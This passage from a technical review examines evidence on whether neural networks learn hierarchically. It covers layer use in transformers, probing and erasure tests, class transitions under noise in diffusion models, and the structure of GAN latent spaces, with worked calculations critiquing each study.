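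Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained only on mathematics used more of their depth, although they examined just four problems this way. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for problems that take more steps, but ordinary training on text seems to encourage this only weakly.

On family stories with ten links, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy also rose and then fell across layers. It reached 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the last, where the model often predicted a blank line to fill in instead of the correct relation. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on.

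Models can also predict easy words at earlier layers than hard ones in ordinary text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined four models with a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of three-token facts, such as "New York City", emerged around layers 27, 20 and 12. The first token needs the most layers, and it makes the others easier to predict.

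Correct early predictions of "the" are weaker evidence that models settle easy predictions in early layers, because a layer that mostly guesses common words will often be right when the answer is a common word, even if it hasn't processed the sentence. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% at the final layer, and the model later replaced almost 80% of these early guesses.

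Gupta and colleagues have better evidence for a separate change between layers. They recorded a model's activations while it classified the sentiment of a text, then inserted them while it answered a multiple-choice question. When they inserted them in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. When they inserted them in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The early layers had not yet limited the model to one set of answers.

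How much a layer seems to matter also depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports layer-removal experiments in which shallow layers mattered most for assigning probabilities to given text and for retrieval, but middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text.

### How to show that one layer builds on another

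A probe might detect in layer 5 that a noun is plural and in layer 9 that the next verb should be plural, but the model could have computed both separately from the words.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a more direct test. It removes the directions from which a linear probe can read a property at one layer, then runs the later layers on what is left. This erasure tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts it with activation patching, which inserts activations from another input to test whether the information is sufficient to produce that behaviour.

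*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that how accurately a property can be decoded from GPT-2 does not indicate how much the model relies on it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) tested reliance by erasing information about singular and plural from BERT layer by layer. The effects suggested that BERT uses this information, and that it moves from the noun to the verb within the first eight layers.

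Erasure tests can also fail to detect information that a model uses. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a model may hold two copies of the same information. If the probe finds one copy and the model uses the other, erasing the first does not change the model's output.

Csordás and colleagues showed that some layers depend on earlier ones, but they removed whole layers' contributions and didn't identify the features involved. A more precise test could use the question about the largest land animal. Erasing every copy of "elephant" from a middle layer should stop "Africa" from forming in a later one, while erasing equally strong but irrelevant features should not. Replacing "elephant" with "kangaroo" should produce "Australia". Erasing "elephant" after "Africa" has formed should make little difference.

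Even this would show only that the model works in successive steps, since a continent is no more abstract than an animal. To test for a hierarchy, researchers could use phrases nested inside longer phrases and keep the distances between words the same. If the model builds a hierarchy, erasing an inner phrase's feature should prevent the outer phrase's feature from forming in a later layer, at every level of nesting.

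## Whether noise level separates class from detail in diffusion models

Erasing a feature from a network's layers shows whether later layers depend on it. With diffusion models, researchers can instead destroy a chosen amount of the information in an image and see which features come back. In artificial strings, the class disappeared abruptly at a threshold while many of the bottom symbols survived. Sclocchi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs.

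### The ImageNet experiment

They used a diffusion model that generates images 256 pixels wide in 1,000 steps. The model received no class label, so only the noisy image itself could keep the class from changing. The experiment went as follows:

1. Take 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class.
2. Add noise to each one up to a chosen step t, then let the model remove it.
3. Feed the original and the new image to ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier that has the right class among its top five guesses 96.9% of the time.
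4. At every layer, rescale each activation by its usual mean and spread, then calculate the cosine similarity between the activations for the two images.
5. Repeat for other values of t.

The early layers changed first, at low noise, and their similarity fell smoothly as the noise increased. The similarity of the classifier's final scores stayed high until about the middle of the process, then dropped sharply. The curves crossed around that point, and beyond it the first layers had the highest similarity. Three ResNets of different widths and depths showed the same general pattern.

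The drop may look sharper than it was because, for each t, Sclocchi and colleagues plotted the most common similarity among the 10,000 images, not the average. Suppose images that keep their class score 0.9 and the others score 0.1. If the share that keep their class falls from 60% to 40%, the most common score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while the average falls only from 0.58 to 0.42. In their follow-up study, they averaged the final-score similarity over 10,000 images and still found a sharp drop, at about 0.6 of the full process, so the class transition in photographs is probably real.

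### What survives beyond the transition

In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel ran forward-backward experiments on photographs of celebrities and concluded that after heavy noise "only large scale features are preserved". Sclocchi and colleagues dispute this. In their examples, a leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at higher noise into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car turned into a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

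The two groups disagree partly because Ho's group meant spatial scale and Sclocchi's group meant compositional level. A butterfly's colours are compositionally low-level, but they may cover much of the picture. If the colours survive the noise, both groups could be right.

The similarity curves leave the question open too. A unit in an early layer responds to only a small patch, but the layer repeats that unit across the image. If both images are bright at the top and dark at the bottom, units that respond to bright patches will be active in the same places. The early-layer activations will then be similar even if no small feature has survived. The crossing therefore shows that something simpler than the class outlasts it, but that could be a coarse arrangement of light and colour.

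The pictures are more direct evidence about small features, but there are only a handful of them. Nobody counted how often an ear or a paw survived, or how often one appeared in the same place by chance.

### Whether the rival accounts had a fair test

Sclocchi and colleagues argue that simpler kinds of data cannot reproduce the crossing. They tested this on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, one centred on a vector of ones and the other on a vector of minus ones, both with a variance of 1 in every direction. A fully connected network with six hidden layers learned to tell the clusters apart perfectly. In the forward-backward experiment, its final scores dropped at about 0.6 of the full process, and its hidden layers showed the same drop without any crossing.

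In this mixture, details had almost no chance of outlasting the class. Each cluster centre is 32 units (the square root of 1,024) from the midpoint, so the variance along the line between the clusters is 1,025, compared with 1 in every other direction. The class becomes uncertain when the standard deviation of the noise, σ, is about 32. By then, the correlation between any other feature and its original value is only 1/(1 + 32²), or about 0.001.

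Photographs are different, because features unrelated to the class, such as overall brightness, can vary enormously. Suppose the mixture has one more direction like this, with a variance of 10,000 in both clusters. Suppose also that an early layer responds equally to brightness and to one fine detail with a variance of 1, so that its similarity is the average of the two correlations. An ideal denoiser would then give these values, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance:

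| Noise σ | Class | Brightness | Fine detail | Early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The curve for the class starts above the curve for the early layer and ends below it, even though the data contain no parts. It is the large-scale feature that survives here, as Ho's group would expect. Such a crossing is therefore weaker evidence for a hierarchy of parts than Sclocchi and colleagues suggest.

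Favero argues in his thesis that a mixture can explain the change of class but not how old low-level features recombine to form a new object. He also argues that models trained on purely Gaussian data would learn global structure before local detail, whereas diffusion models of text and images do the opposite. This second argument is stronger for text than for images, because image models may learn local detail first as a result of the U-Net's small filters, as Wang and Pehlevan suggest.

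Photographs have both classes and strong variation within them, but neither comparison tested an alternative model with both. The mixture lacked the variation, and the Gaussian textures in the follow-up had strong coarse patterns but no classes. A fair comparison would use a model with many classes, each with the power spectrum of real photographs, and pass its images through the same classifier.

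### Changes that occur in blocks

The follow-up study examined which parts of an image or text change together. Sclocchi and colleagues took one original, ran the forward-backward experiment many times at the same noise level, and recorded which tokens changed in each run. For two positions i and j, let C_ij be the covariance of their changes. The susceptibility is

χ = (sum of C_ij over all pairs, including i = j) / (sum of C_ii).

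χ is 1 if tokens change independently, and 5 if they change in blocks of five where either all the tokens in a block change or none do.

In the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), the blocks are longest at the class transition. Near the threshold, each level of the tree multiplies a small deviation from it by a fixed factor, so a smaller deviation takes more levels to grow large. From this, Sclocchi and colleagues calculated that block length scales as the distance from the threshold to the power −ν. In their example, ν was about 1.78, so halving the distance makes the blocks about 3.4 times as long.

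For text, they used a masked diffusion language model, which hides words instead of adding numerical noise and then fills them in. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText and ran each one 50 times at every masking level. When few tokens were masked, isolated words changed. As more were masked, the changes formed clusters, which grew to 7 to 8 tokens long at about 60% masking and then shrank. The susceptibility also peaked at about 60%.

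Sclocchi and colleagues take this peak as proof of a phase transition in language. But a block of 7 or 8 tokens is closer to a phrase than to a topic, and they counted correlations only up to a distance of ten tokens. In one of their examples, a passage about a battle in the Korean War was masked and rewritten. With half of its tokens masked, the rewritten passage was still about North Korean attacks. With 70% masked, it mentioned soldiers alongside "farm crews and miners", and with 90% masked, it described an archaeological site. In this example, the passage kept its subject well past the masking level where the blocks were longest.

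The theory does not predict where the peak should be in English. In the version of the RHM with masking, the peak came at about 30%. A control for text would also help, such as sequences in which each word depends only on the few words before it. If those sequences also produced a peak, a peak would be a sign of short-range correlation rather than nested phrases.

For images, they divided each one into a 7-by-7 grid and used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to turn each patch into a list of 768 numbers. They measured how much a patch had altered by the size of the change in these numbers. Across 344 photographs, with 128 runs for each, the susceptibility peaked at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full process, close to the class transition, whereas in the Gaussian textures it peaked at the maximum noise.

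A peak in χ can also arise without a tree. Suppose each of the 49 patches changes with a probability of 90% if the class changes and 30% if it doesn't, but is otherwise independent of the others. When the class never changes, χ is 1. When it changes in half of the runs, χ is 19, because all the patches depend on the same event. When it changes in 99% of the runs, χ falls to about 2.8, because the change is almost certain. With a thousand classes, heavy noise almost always produces a different class, so even a mixture of unstructured clusters could have a peak.

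The way the correlations vary with distance is better evidence. In this simple mixture, neighbouring patches and opposite corners would be equally correlated. In the real images, the correlations declined with distance and extended furthest near the transition. Favero emphasises that mixtures have no spatial structure and so no growing correlation length. However, a grid only seven patches wide leaves little room to measure this growth, and the comparison with Gaussian textures used the raw field rather than CLIP's patches. The finding favours the tree over a mixture or a Gaussian texture alone, but it doesn't exclude a model that combines classes with spatial correlations.

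### When a sample's class becomes fixed

Two other groups have studied the class transition without assuming any parts. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call it speciation. They start from data in two classes that differ along the leading principal component. If that component has variance Λ, and t is a noising time at which the original has shrunk to a fraction e^(−t) of its strength, speciation happens when

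Λ · e^(−2t) = 1.

For large Λ, this means the noise σ is about √Λ. According to the variance account, this is also the point at which half of the correlation along the component is gone.

To observe speciation, Biroli and colleagues let the model remove noise until time t, made two copies of the partly denoised sample, and completed each with different random numbers. If the model denoises perfectly, the copies have the same chance of sharing a class as the two images in a forward-backward experiment. In a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, this chance falls from 100% to 50% as t increases, and it is about 77.5% at the speciation time. They report that tests on subsets of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN (a collection of scenes and objects) confirmed their predictions.

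This is an advantage over the tree account, which cannot yet predict a transition time for photographs. But the formula requires the class to lie along the leading component. This assumption is reasonable for two chosen classes, such as horses and cars, but much less so for ImageNet's thousand classes, where the leading component is more likely to be something like brightness.

Li and Chen (2024) prove a more general result for mixtures with many clusters in *Critical windows*. A critical window is a narrow range of noise levels in which a feature of the final image becomes fixed. In their theory, two clusters become indistinguishable roughly when σ reaches the distance between their centres. One of their simulations has clusters at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100 on a line. The second cluster is 200 units from its neighbour and 29,800 from the nearest cluster in the other pair. A sample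 from it should therefore return to the same cluster if σ is well below 200, to either cluster of its pair if σ is between these distances, and to any of the four if σ is well above 29,800. The simulation agreed with their bounds.

Li and Chen describe such a diffusion model as a hierarchical sampler, because generation first selects a pair of clusters and then one cluster from that pair. The hierarchy contains categories rather than parts, and its order depends on the distance between them. Their definition of a tree requires broader groups to be further apart, but not all real categories are arranged this way.

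The theorems require clearly separated groups, but many features of photographs vary continuously. Li and Chen point out that an orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than it turns purple, so colour may have no single window.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extends the theory to any generator that reverses a step-by-step loss of information, including language models that write from left to right. It also shows that the order of the windows can be arbitrary. If an engineer hides the entries of a list in a chosen order, the generator will determine them in the reverse order, regardless of what the entries mean. A generator's hierarchy may therefore match that of the data if the same kind of process produced both, but in general it may not.

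One of their examples helps explain why a topic can survive more masking than a phrase. Suppose only two texts are possible and they differ in n places. A masked copy could have come from either text only if all n places are masked. If each place is masked independently with probability t, this happens with probability t^n. With 60% masking, that is 22% for texts that differ in three places. For texts that differ in 30 places, it is only 4% even with 90% masking. The subject of a passage survives because it affects many words, each of which is evidence for it.

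Theories of other kinds of data give similar windows. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the speciation analysis to data made of two symbols. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that coupling two types of data splits the transition, with separate speciation times for what the two have in common and for how they differ. The common part and the difference, like the two templates in the RBM example, are not parts or kinds of each other. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) shows how to locate a window using the denoiser alone. The method measures how well a noisy input matches the denoiser's reconstruction, then subtracts the match expected for data with no structure.

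*Diffusion models*, a master's thesis by Maziane (2023), reports that feature choices develop gradually over the denoising steps and that the noise schedule guides which features survive. Other work may find sudden transitions partly because it measures the change differently. If each image's class becomes fixed suddenly but at its own noise level, the average over many images will change gradually. The schedule also determines how many steps the model spends at each noise level, so the same change can look abrupt or slow depending on the schedule.

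*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) distinguishes how a whole population of samples behaves from how certain a single image's outcome is, and compares trained models with their training data. On CIFAR-10, the EDM family of models became committed to classes in the same way as the data, except that they generated some classes too often. After the researchers reweighted the data to match the models' class proportions, the models and the data agreed for each pair of classes as closely as two halves of the data agreed with each other. Models given class labels matched the data without reweighting, as long as the researchers generated each class equally often.

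This suggests that commitment time depends mainly on the data and the noise, and little on how a particular network represents them. It doesn't show which property of the data matters, since clusters and trees of parts would both produce a commitment time. But the method could help test whether broad distinctions settle before narrow ones. If they do, pairs such as cat and lorry should separate at higher noise than pairs such as cat and dog, even after allowing for the pixel distance between the classes.

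### Text-to-image models

The main ImageNet experiments used models that work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion instead adds and removes noise in a compressed representation of the image, and it generates images from a written prompt. Li and Chen generated 250 pictures of cars with version 2.1, added noise for up to 490 of its 500 steps, and used CLIP to label each car's background, size and strength of colour before and after.

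The share of pictures that kept the same background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490. Agreement on the size of the car fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490. Agreement on colour declined less sharply and at lower noise, mostly between steps 450 and 470. Li and Chen infer that the model determines the background and size before the colour, since generation runs from high noise to low.

Spatial scale alone doesn't obviously predict this order, because a car's colour covers as much of the picture as the car does. But colour might have little variance in the compressed code, which would make the result consistent with the variance account. The prompt also specified a "brightly colored car". If nearly all the cars were bright, two unrelated pictures would often agree on colour, which would limit how far agreement could fall. And because the prompt specified a car, the experiment doesn't test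 the order of class and detail.

A second test used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and a process of 100 steps. Between steps 80 and 84, the share of portraits that CLIP assigned to the same gender as the original fell from over 80% to roughly 50%, the level expected by chance if both labels were equally common. This is a clear example of a narrow window, but researchers would need to compare gender with other distinctions in the same pictures to place it in an order.

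*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) illustrates a similar range in Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers added noise to a generated image, then denoised it with either a correct or an incorrect caption. The caption changed the content meaningfully without replacing the original picture only at noise levels between about 0.73 and 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.96, the model followed the caption closely but overwrote the image. This fits the idea that some of a picture survives a change in its content. However, the illustration uses only one image, and its range isn't comparable with the 0.6 to 0.7 found on ImageNet because the two models measure noise differently.

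### How to separate parts from sizes

An addition to the ImageNet experiment would address the dispute with Ho's group. Researchers could filter out every pattern larger than, say, an ear from both images before comparing the early layers. If the early-layer similarity beyond the class transition disappeared, the features that survived the change of class would have been coarse patterns. If the similarity remained well above the level for unrelated images, small features would have survived.

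This would separate fine features from coarse ones, but it would not show that the fine features were parts of anything larger. To show that, researchers need images in which they control the size of features separately from how they combine. In one set of computer-generated animals, the species could depend on how large body parts fit together, while the coat's texture varied at random. In another, the species could depend on a combination of small marks on the coat, while body shape varied at random. Researchers could train a diffusion model on each set and check the marks, body parts and species against the known design.

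If spatial scale determines what survives, the body should outlast the coat in both sets, whether the body or the coat defines the species. Under the compositional account, the species should survive low noise more reliably than any single part that defines it, because the other parts can correct an error. Beyond the transition, the species should match the original no more often than chance, while some of its parts still match. This should happen whether the parts are large or small.

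The most specific test would change only the rules for combining parts. Suppose marks combine into pairs, those pairs into larger pairs, and so on up to the species. According to the RHM, a very tall tree of this kind has a class transition only if fewer than half of the possible pairs are legal. Researchers could make two sets of images, one with a quarter of the possible pairs legal and the other with three quarters. Both sets would use the same marks at the same sizes and contrast, with rules chosen to keep the pixel covariance almost the same. The Gaussian account predicts the same result for both sets, because it depends only on that covariance. The compositional account predicts a sharp class transition in the first set and none in the second.

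## Whether GAN latent directions separate classes or levels

The claim that GANs learn hierarchically concerns their latent space, because a GAN generates an image in a single pass and has no noise levels at which the class could be determined before the details. Toledo-Marín and colleagues base the claim on one study, by Toledo-Marín and Glazier, which found that images of each handwritten digit cluster around a few latent directions.

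### How to make a quasi-eigenvector

Toledo-Marín and Glazier trained a GAN with 100 latent numbers on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Separately, they trained a classifier that recognised 98.9% of the test images. To get latent vectors for real images, they also needed an encoder. They then built their directions as follows:

1. Train the encoder while keeping the generator and the classifier fixed. The encoder has to find latent vectors from which the generator can reproduce the original image. There is also a penalty, with a weight of 100, if the classifier misreads the reproduced digit.
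2. For each digit, collect ten sets of 5,000 latent vectors. The first set comes from encoding training images. For the other nine, draw random latent vectors, generate an image from each, and sort the vectors by the digit that the classifier assigns.
3. Average the vectors in each set, which gives 100 averages.
4. Make the averages perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt method. It takes the vectors in turn, subtracts from each one whatever part points along the earlier ones, and rescales the remainder to a fixed length.

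For example, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the first stays unchanged. Subtracting 0.8 times the first from the second leaves (0, 0.6), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1), which is 53 degrees from the original second vector.

Any latent vector z is a weighted sum of the 100 quasi-eigenvectors:

z = c₁ξ₁ + c₂ξ₂ + … + c₁₀₀ξ₁₀₀

To classify a test image, Toledo-Marín and Glazier encoded it and picked the digit whose quasi-eigenvector had the largest coefficient in absolute value. This was right for about 92% of the images. The right digit had one of the four largest coefficients for 98.9% of the images, which they note equals the classifier's accuracy. But the classifier's accuracy is based on one prediction per image, and four different digits chosen at random would include the right one 40% of the time.

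All the averages produced clear digits before the Gram-Schmidt step, but only about 20 of the 100 quasi-eigenvectors did. Those 20 or so were useful for editing images. Toledo-Marín and Glazier turned a 0 into a 1, then a 2, and so on up to 9, by rotating latent vectors from one digit's direction to the next.

### A matrix that treats every direction alike

Toledo-Marín and Glazier call their directions quasi-eigenvectors because together they can express any latent vector and each one represents a feature. They are also eigenvectors of a matrix A, the sum of ξₖξₖᵀ over all 100 directions, but so is every other latent vector. Each ξₖ has a squared length of 100, so its dot product with z is 100cₖ. Multiplying z by A therefore gives

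Az = ξ₁(ξ₁ · z) + … + ξ₁₀₀(ξ₁₀₀ · z)

= 100(c₁ξ₁ + … + c₁₀₀ξ₁₀₀) = 100z.

Any other 100 perpendicular vectors of the same length would give the same matrix, even if they were unrelated to digits.

Toledo-Marín and Glazier also conclude that the digits' clusters are linearly independent, meaning no cluster's direction is a weighted sum of the others. But ten vectors in 100 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, even if random. The Gram-Schmidt method produces the right angles between the final directions, so those are not a finding either.

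That method also removes the information that could reveal a hierarchy of categories. Suppose a GAN generates leopards, jaguars and lorries. If its latent space reflected such a hierarchy, the average vectors for leopard and jaguar would form a smaller angle than those for leopard and lorry. The Gram-Schmidt step makes both angles 90 degrees.

A test of levels would have to compare the averages before that step, using classes that belong to broader groups. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, would be a reasonable choice because it has sandals, trainers and ankle boots as well as shirts and bags. If the three kinds of footwear had similar averages, researchers would still need to check whether similar pixels alone explained this. The test is not possible with handwritten digits because their classes do not form broader groups.

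### What the encoder contributes

The procedure uses labels twice, in the encoder's penalty and in sorting the latent vectors. Sorting by label is hard to avoid in any study of classes, but the penalty is a bigger problem because the test images go through the same encoder. The 92% therefore measures whether an encoder trained with labels puts new images of a 3 near earlier ones.

Another of their results suggests that the encoder places images in an unusual part of the latent space. For 99% of the test images, the largest coefficient belonged to one of the ten quasi-eigenvectors made from encoded images. For random latent vectors, the figure would be only 10%, because their distribution is the same in every direction and the largest coefficient is equally likely to belong to any of the 100 quasi-eigenvectors. The clusters may therefore be poor evidence of how the generator uses the rest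 of the space.

The nine sets of random vectors are better evidence about the generator because the encoder played no part in making them. When Toledo-Marín and Glazier averaged random vectors that produced the same digit, the average produced that digit too. This would happen with any convex region, even if the points didn't form a cluster, because the average of points in such a region also lies inside it.

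The 2021 preprint and the 2023 *PLOS ONE* version use the same method and give the same main figures. Neither compares the results with those from an untrained generator, shuffled labels or an encoder trained without the penalty. Toledo-Marín and Glazier leave other image collections and latent space sizes to future work. They write that it is "not obvious" why the digits cluster, and compare the process to symmetry breaking. The latent vectors come from the same rotationally symmetric distribution before and after training, so any change must be in how the generator responds to them.

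### Whether training sorts images by class

Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) had already made part of the missing comparison in *Generator Reversal*. They found latent vectors for real images without an encoder or labels. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the generator's output resembled the image.

They did this for 1,024 handwritten digits, then used the labels to calculate the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, which was 0.1 for an untrained generator and 1.9 for a trained one. The untrained generator could still reproduce images reasonably well, so a failed search probably doesn't explain the low ratio.

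This is better evidence that training organises a latent space by class than the 92% figure is, but it comes from one small sample. Kilcher and colleagues also present the ratios with a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture that keeps near neighbours together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

In *ClusterGAN*, Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. They found no visible clusters in the latent spaces of ordinary GANs trained on the same digits, whether they drew the latent vectors from a uniform distribution, a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. They argue that this is expected because, if a generator turns a normal distribution into realistic digits, reversing it should turn digits back into a normal distribution, which has no gaps.

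The two studies used different GANs and different ways of finding latent vectors, and either difference could explain their disagreement. But a latent space can also separate classes without clustering them. Suppose an image's class depends only on whether the first of 100 normally distributed latent numbers is positive. A linear probe could then identify the class perfectly, even though there would be no gap between the classes. The typical distance between two vectors would be 14.10 if they belonged to the same class and 14.19 if they didn't, because the other 99 numbers contribute nearly all of the distance.

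### Changing the latent distribution

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the generator's input to get clusters with gaps between them. Part of their latent vector is a list of ten numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The other part is normal noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so vectors with the 1 in different positions are always far apart. They also trained an encoder to recover the latent vector from the generated image.

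Although training used no labels, each of the ten positions came to produce mainly one digit. When the researchers encoded real digits, the resulting groups matched the labels with 95% accuracy. A version that replaced the encoder with a gradient descent search for latent vectors did equally well, so on this dataset the accuracy seems to come mostly from the changed distribution. However, the researchers had to supply the number of classes. Accuracy fell to 72% with seven positions instead of ten, and to 84% with 13.

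*Effect of The Latent Structure on Clustering with GANs* (Mishra, Jayendran and Prathosh, 2020) gives a more general argument for such designs. A normal distribution covers one connected region, and a continuous function cannot split a connected region into separate pieces. An ordinary generator can therefore always produce some images between any two classes, though they may be very rare.

They conclude that a GAN reproduces the groups in its data only if three conditions hold: the latent distribution has separate groups, a second network can recover the group from a generated image, and the sizes of the latent groups match those in the data. To test this, they merged similar classes into five groups of unequal size and compared GANs that met different conditions:

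| Separate latent groups | Network that reverses the generator | Matching sizes | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 51% | 62% |
| Yes | No | No | 71% | 77% |
| No | Yes | No | 76% | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 74% | 81% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 96% | 92% |

The GAN that met all three conditions was clearly the best. But the GAN with a reversing network and no separate latent groups did better on digits than the one with separate groups alone, so changing the distribution is not the only thing that helps. The rows also represent different published designs, so it is hard to attribute a difference to any single condition. When the groups were equal in size, matching the sizes made almost no difference.

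Even a clean cluster may not match a class that people would name. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the groups that Mukherjee and colleagues obtained followed features such as a blue or white background, and a blue background is common to aeroplanes, birds and ships. On photographs of celebrities, Mishra and colleagues set the sizes of two latent groups to 23.9% and 76.1%, the proportions of people with and without black hair, and the GAN separated the photographs by hair colour. The same photographs could also be divided by glasses or moustaches, so what the clusters represent depends partly on the group sizes that engineers choose.

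### Directions derived from the generator

Researchers can look for the directions that change the image most, instead of starting from labels. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues did this with principal component analysis. For StyleGAN2, they sampled a million latent vectors, computed their style codes and found the directions along which the codes varied most.

In all the models examined, only the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint and scene layout. Later ones controlled appearance, background and detail. For pictures of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and changed the cat's appearance. Doing the reverse kept the appearance and changed the pose.

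When Härkönen and colleagues repeated this with eight random directions, the images barely changed, partly because eight random directions out of 512 account for only about 1.6% of the variance on average. A stricter control would use larger steps along the random directions, so that the images changed by the same amount overall. Härkönen and colleagues did use larger steps when they displayed single random directions, and each direction still mixed pose with appearance.

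The order of the components also depends on the training set. In one set, the photographs of faces were carefully aligned, so none of the components moved the face across the picture. The first component controlled apparent gender, and the second mixed gender with head rotation. This order is expected if components are ranked by variance. It would be odd if they followed a fixed scale of abstraction, because pose should then have the same rank for cats and people.

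Components can also combine attributes that merely occur together in the training photographs. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, while a family car was more likely to appear in woods or on city streets. Rotating a dog's head often opened its mouth.

Härkönen and colleagues studied BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They found the principal components of the first layer's activations, then worked out which latent directions produced them. The components looked the same across classes. Component 6, for example, controlled zoom in every class they tested, and they used directions found with huskies to edit a lighthouse, a castle and a barn. Some later components meant different things in different classes, so a bluer image could suggest winter in one and night in another.

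This is consistent with the finding that digits occupy separate regions, because BigGAN receives the class as a separate vector, which Härkönen and colleagues held fixed in each experiment. That vector already determines that the image shows a husky, so the remaining latent numbers only have to account for differences between pictures of huskies.

Härkönen and colleagues found no sign that StyleGAN2's style codes form clusters, such as one with glasses and one without. StyleGAN2 has no class vector, but the network that produces the codes could have learned to cluster them. Instead, the distribution of codes had a single peak along each principal component they plotted, and the components were nearly independent of one another. A small cluster could still be hidden under a larger peak, but the result supports the argument that clusters rarely form unless the design encourages them.

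### Measuring how fast the image changes

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, ranked directions by their effect on the image itself. If δ is a small step from a latent vector z, the squared difference between the two images is approximately

d² ≈ δᵀHδ,

where H is a matrix calculated from the generator. They measured the difference with a network that approximates human judgements of similarity, and comparing pixels directly gave much the same matrix.

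The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the image changes fastest. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, a step of 0.1 along the first changes the image as much as a step of 1 along the second. The eigenvalues of H therefore rank its directions, which those of the matrix A can't do because they are all 100. In the GANs that Wang and Ponce examined, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude.

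In the part of BigGAN's latent space that doesn't specify the class, the top eigenvectors changed an animal's size, how close it appeared and the direction of its head. Lower-ranked ones changed the background, the shading or barely visible details. In this part, 29 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 99% of the eigenvalue total. In the part that specifies the class, 8 of 128 were enough, so fewer directions account for most of the differences between classes than for most of those within them.

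Training seems to produce much of this concentration. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, the eigenvalues became more even and the largest one shrank in most of the GANs. In BigGAN, later layers also strongly amplified the directions that the first layers amplified most, but not after shuffling. A network with the same design and the same weights in a different order can therefore lack the pattern, although the test doesn't show which property of the training images produced it.

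The directions are ranked by variance. Each eigenvalue measures how much the generated images vary along its direction, with visual differences weighted roughly as people would weight them. This ranking has no clear connection with parts or kinds, since a head turned to the left is neither a part of a head nor a more general kind of head. Spatial scale does not fully explain it either, because a background can fill most of a picture and still rank below the animal's pose.

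Directions with large effects tend to be the ones people can describe. Wang and Ponce examined BigGAN directions that William Peebles and colleagues had found by another method and sorted into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. They calculated the share of each direction's squared length that lies in the top ten dimensions. The share was above 0.95 for all but one of the interpretable directions. It averaged about 0.10 for the uninterpretable ones, close to the 0.08 expected for a random direction in 128 dimensions.

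This large difference may arise simply because people can't name a change they can barely see, so any direction with a very small effect will seem uninterpretable.

Wang and Ponce's study of 185 people supports this explanation. Participants looked at images from four GANs and reported whether they saw a change. They also rated, from 1 to 9, how consistent the change was across five starting images and how hard it was to describe.

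| Direction | Saw a change | Consistency | Difficulty of describing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 eigenvectors | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random directions outside the top 15 | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Bottom 10 eigenvectors | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

The steps along the top eigenvectors were 5 to 10 times smaller than the others. With larger steps, the random directions were about as easy to describe as the top eigenvectors, and their effects were only slightly less consistent. A high rank therefore makes a direction efficient for editing images, but it doesn't make the change much more meaningful to people.

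### From layout to colour across StyleGAN's layers

Latent directions alone do not give a clear hierarchy, but StyleGAN also lets researchers apply a direction at only some layers. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) trained a StyleGAN on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, and used this method to find which layers control different properties of a room.

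They generated 500,000 images and used existing programs to score them for the position of the walls, the type of room, attributes such as indoor lighting, and colour. For each property, they took the 2,000 images with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest, and found the flat boundary that best separated their latent codes. They then moved the codes of 1,000 new images across the boundary, a few layers at a time, and scored the images again. The average increase in score measures how strongly those layers control the property.

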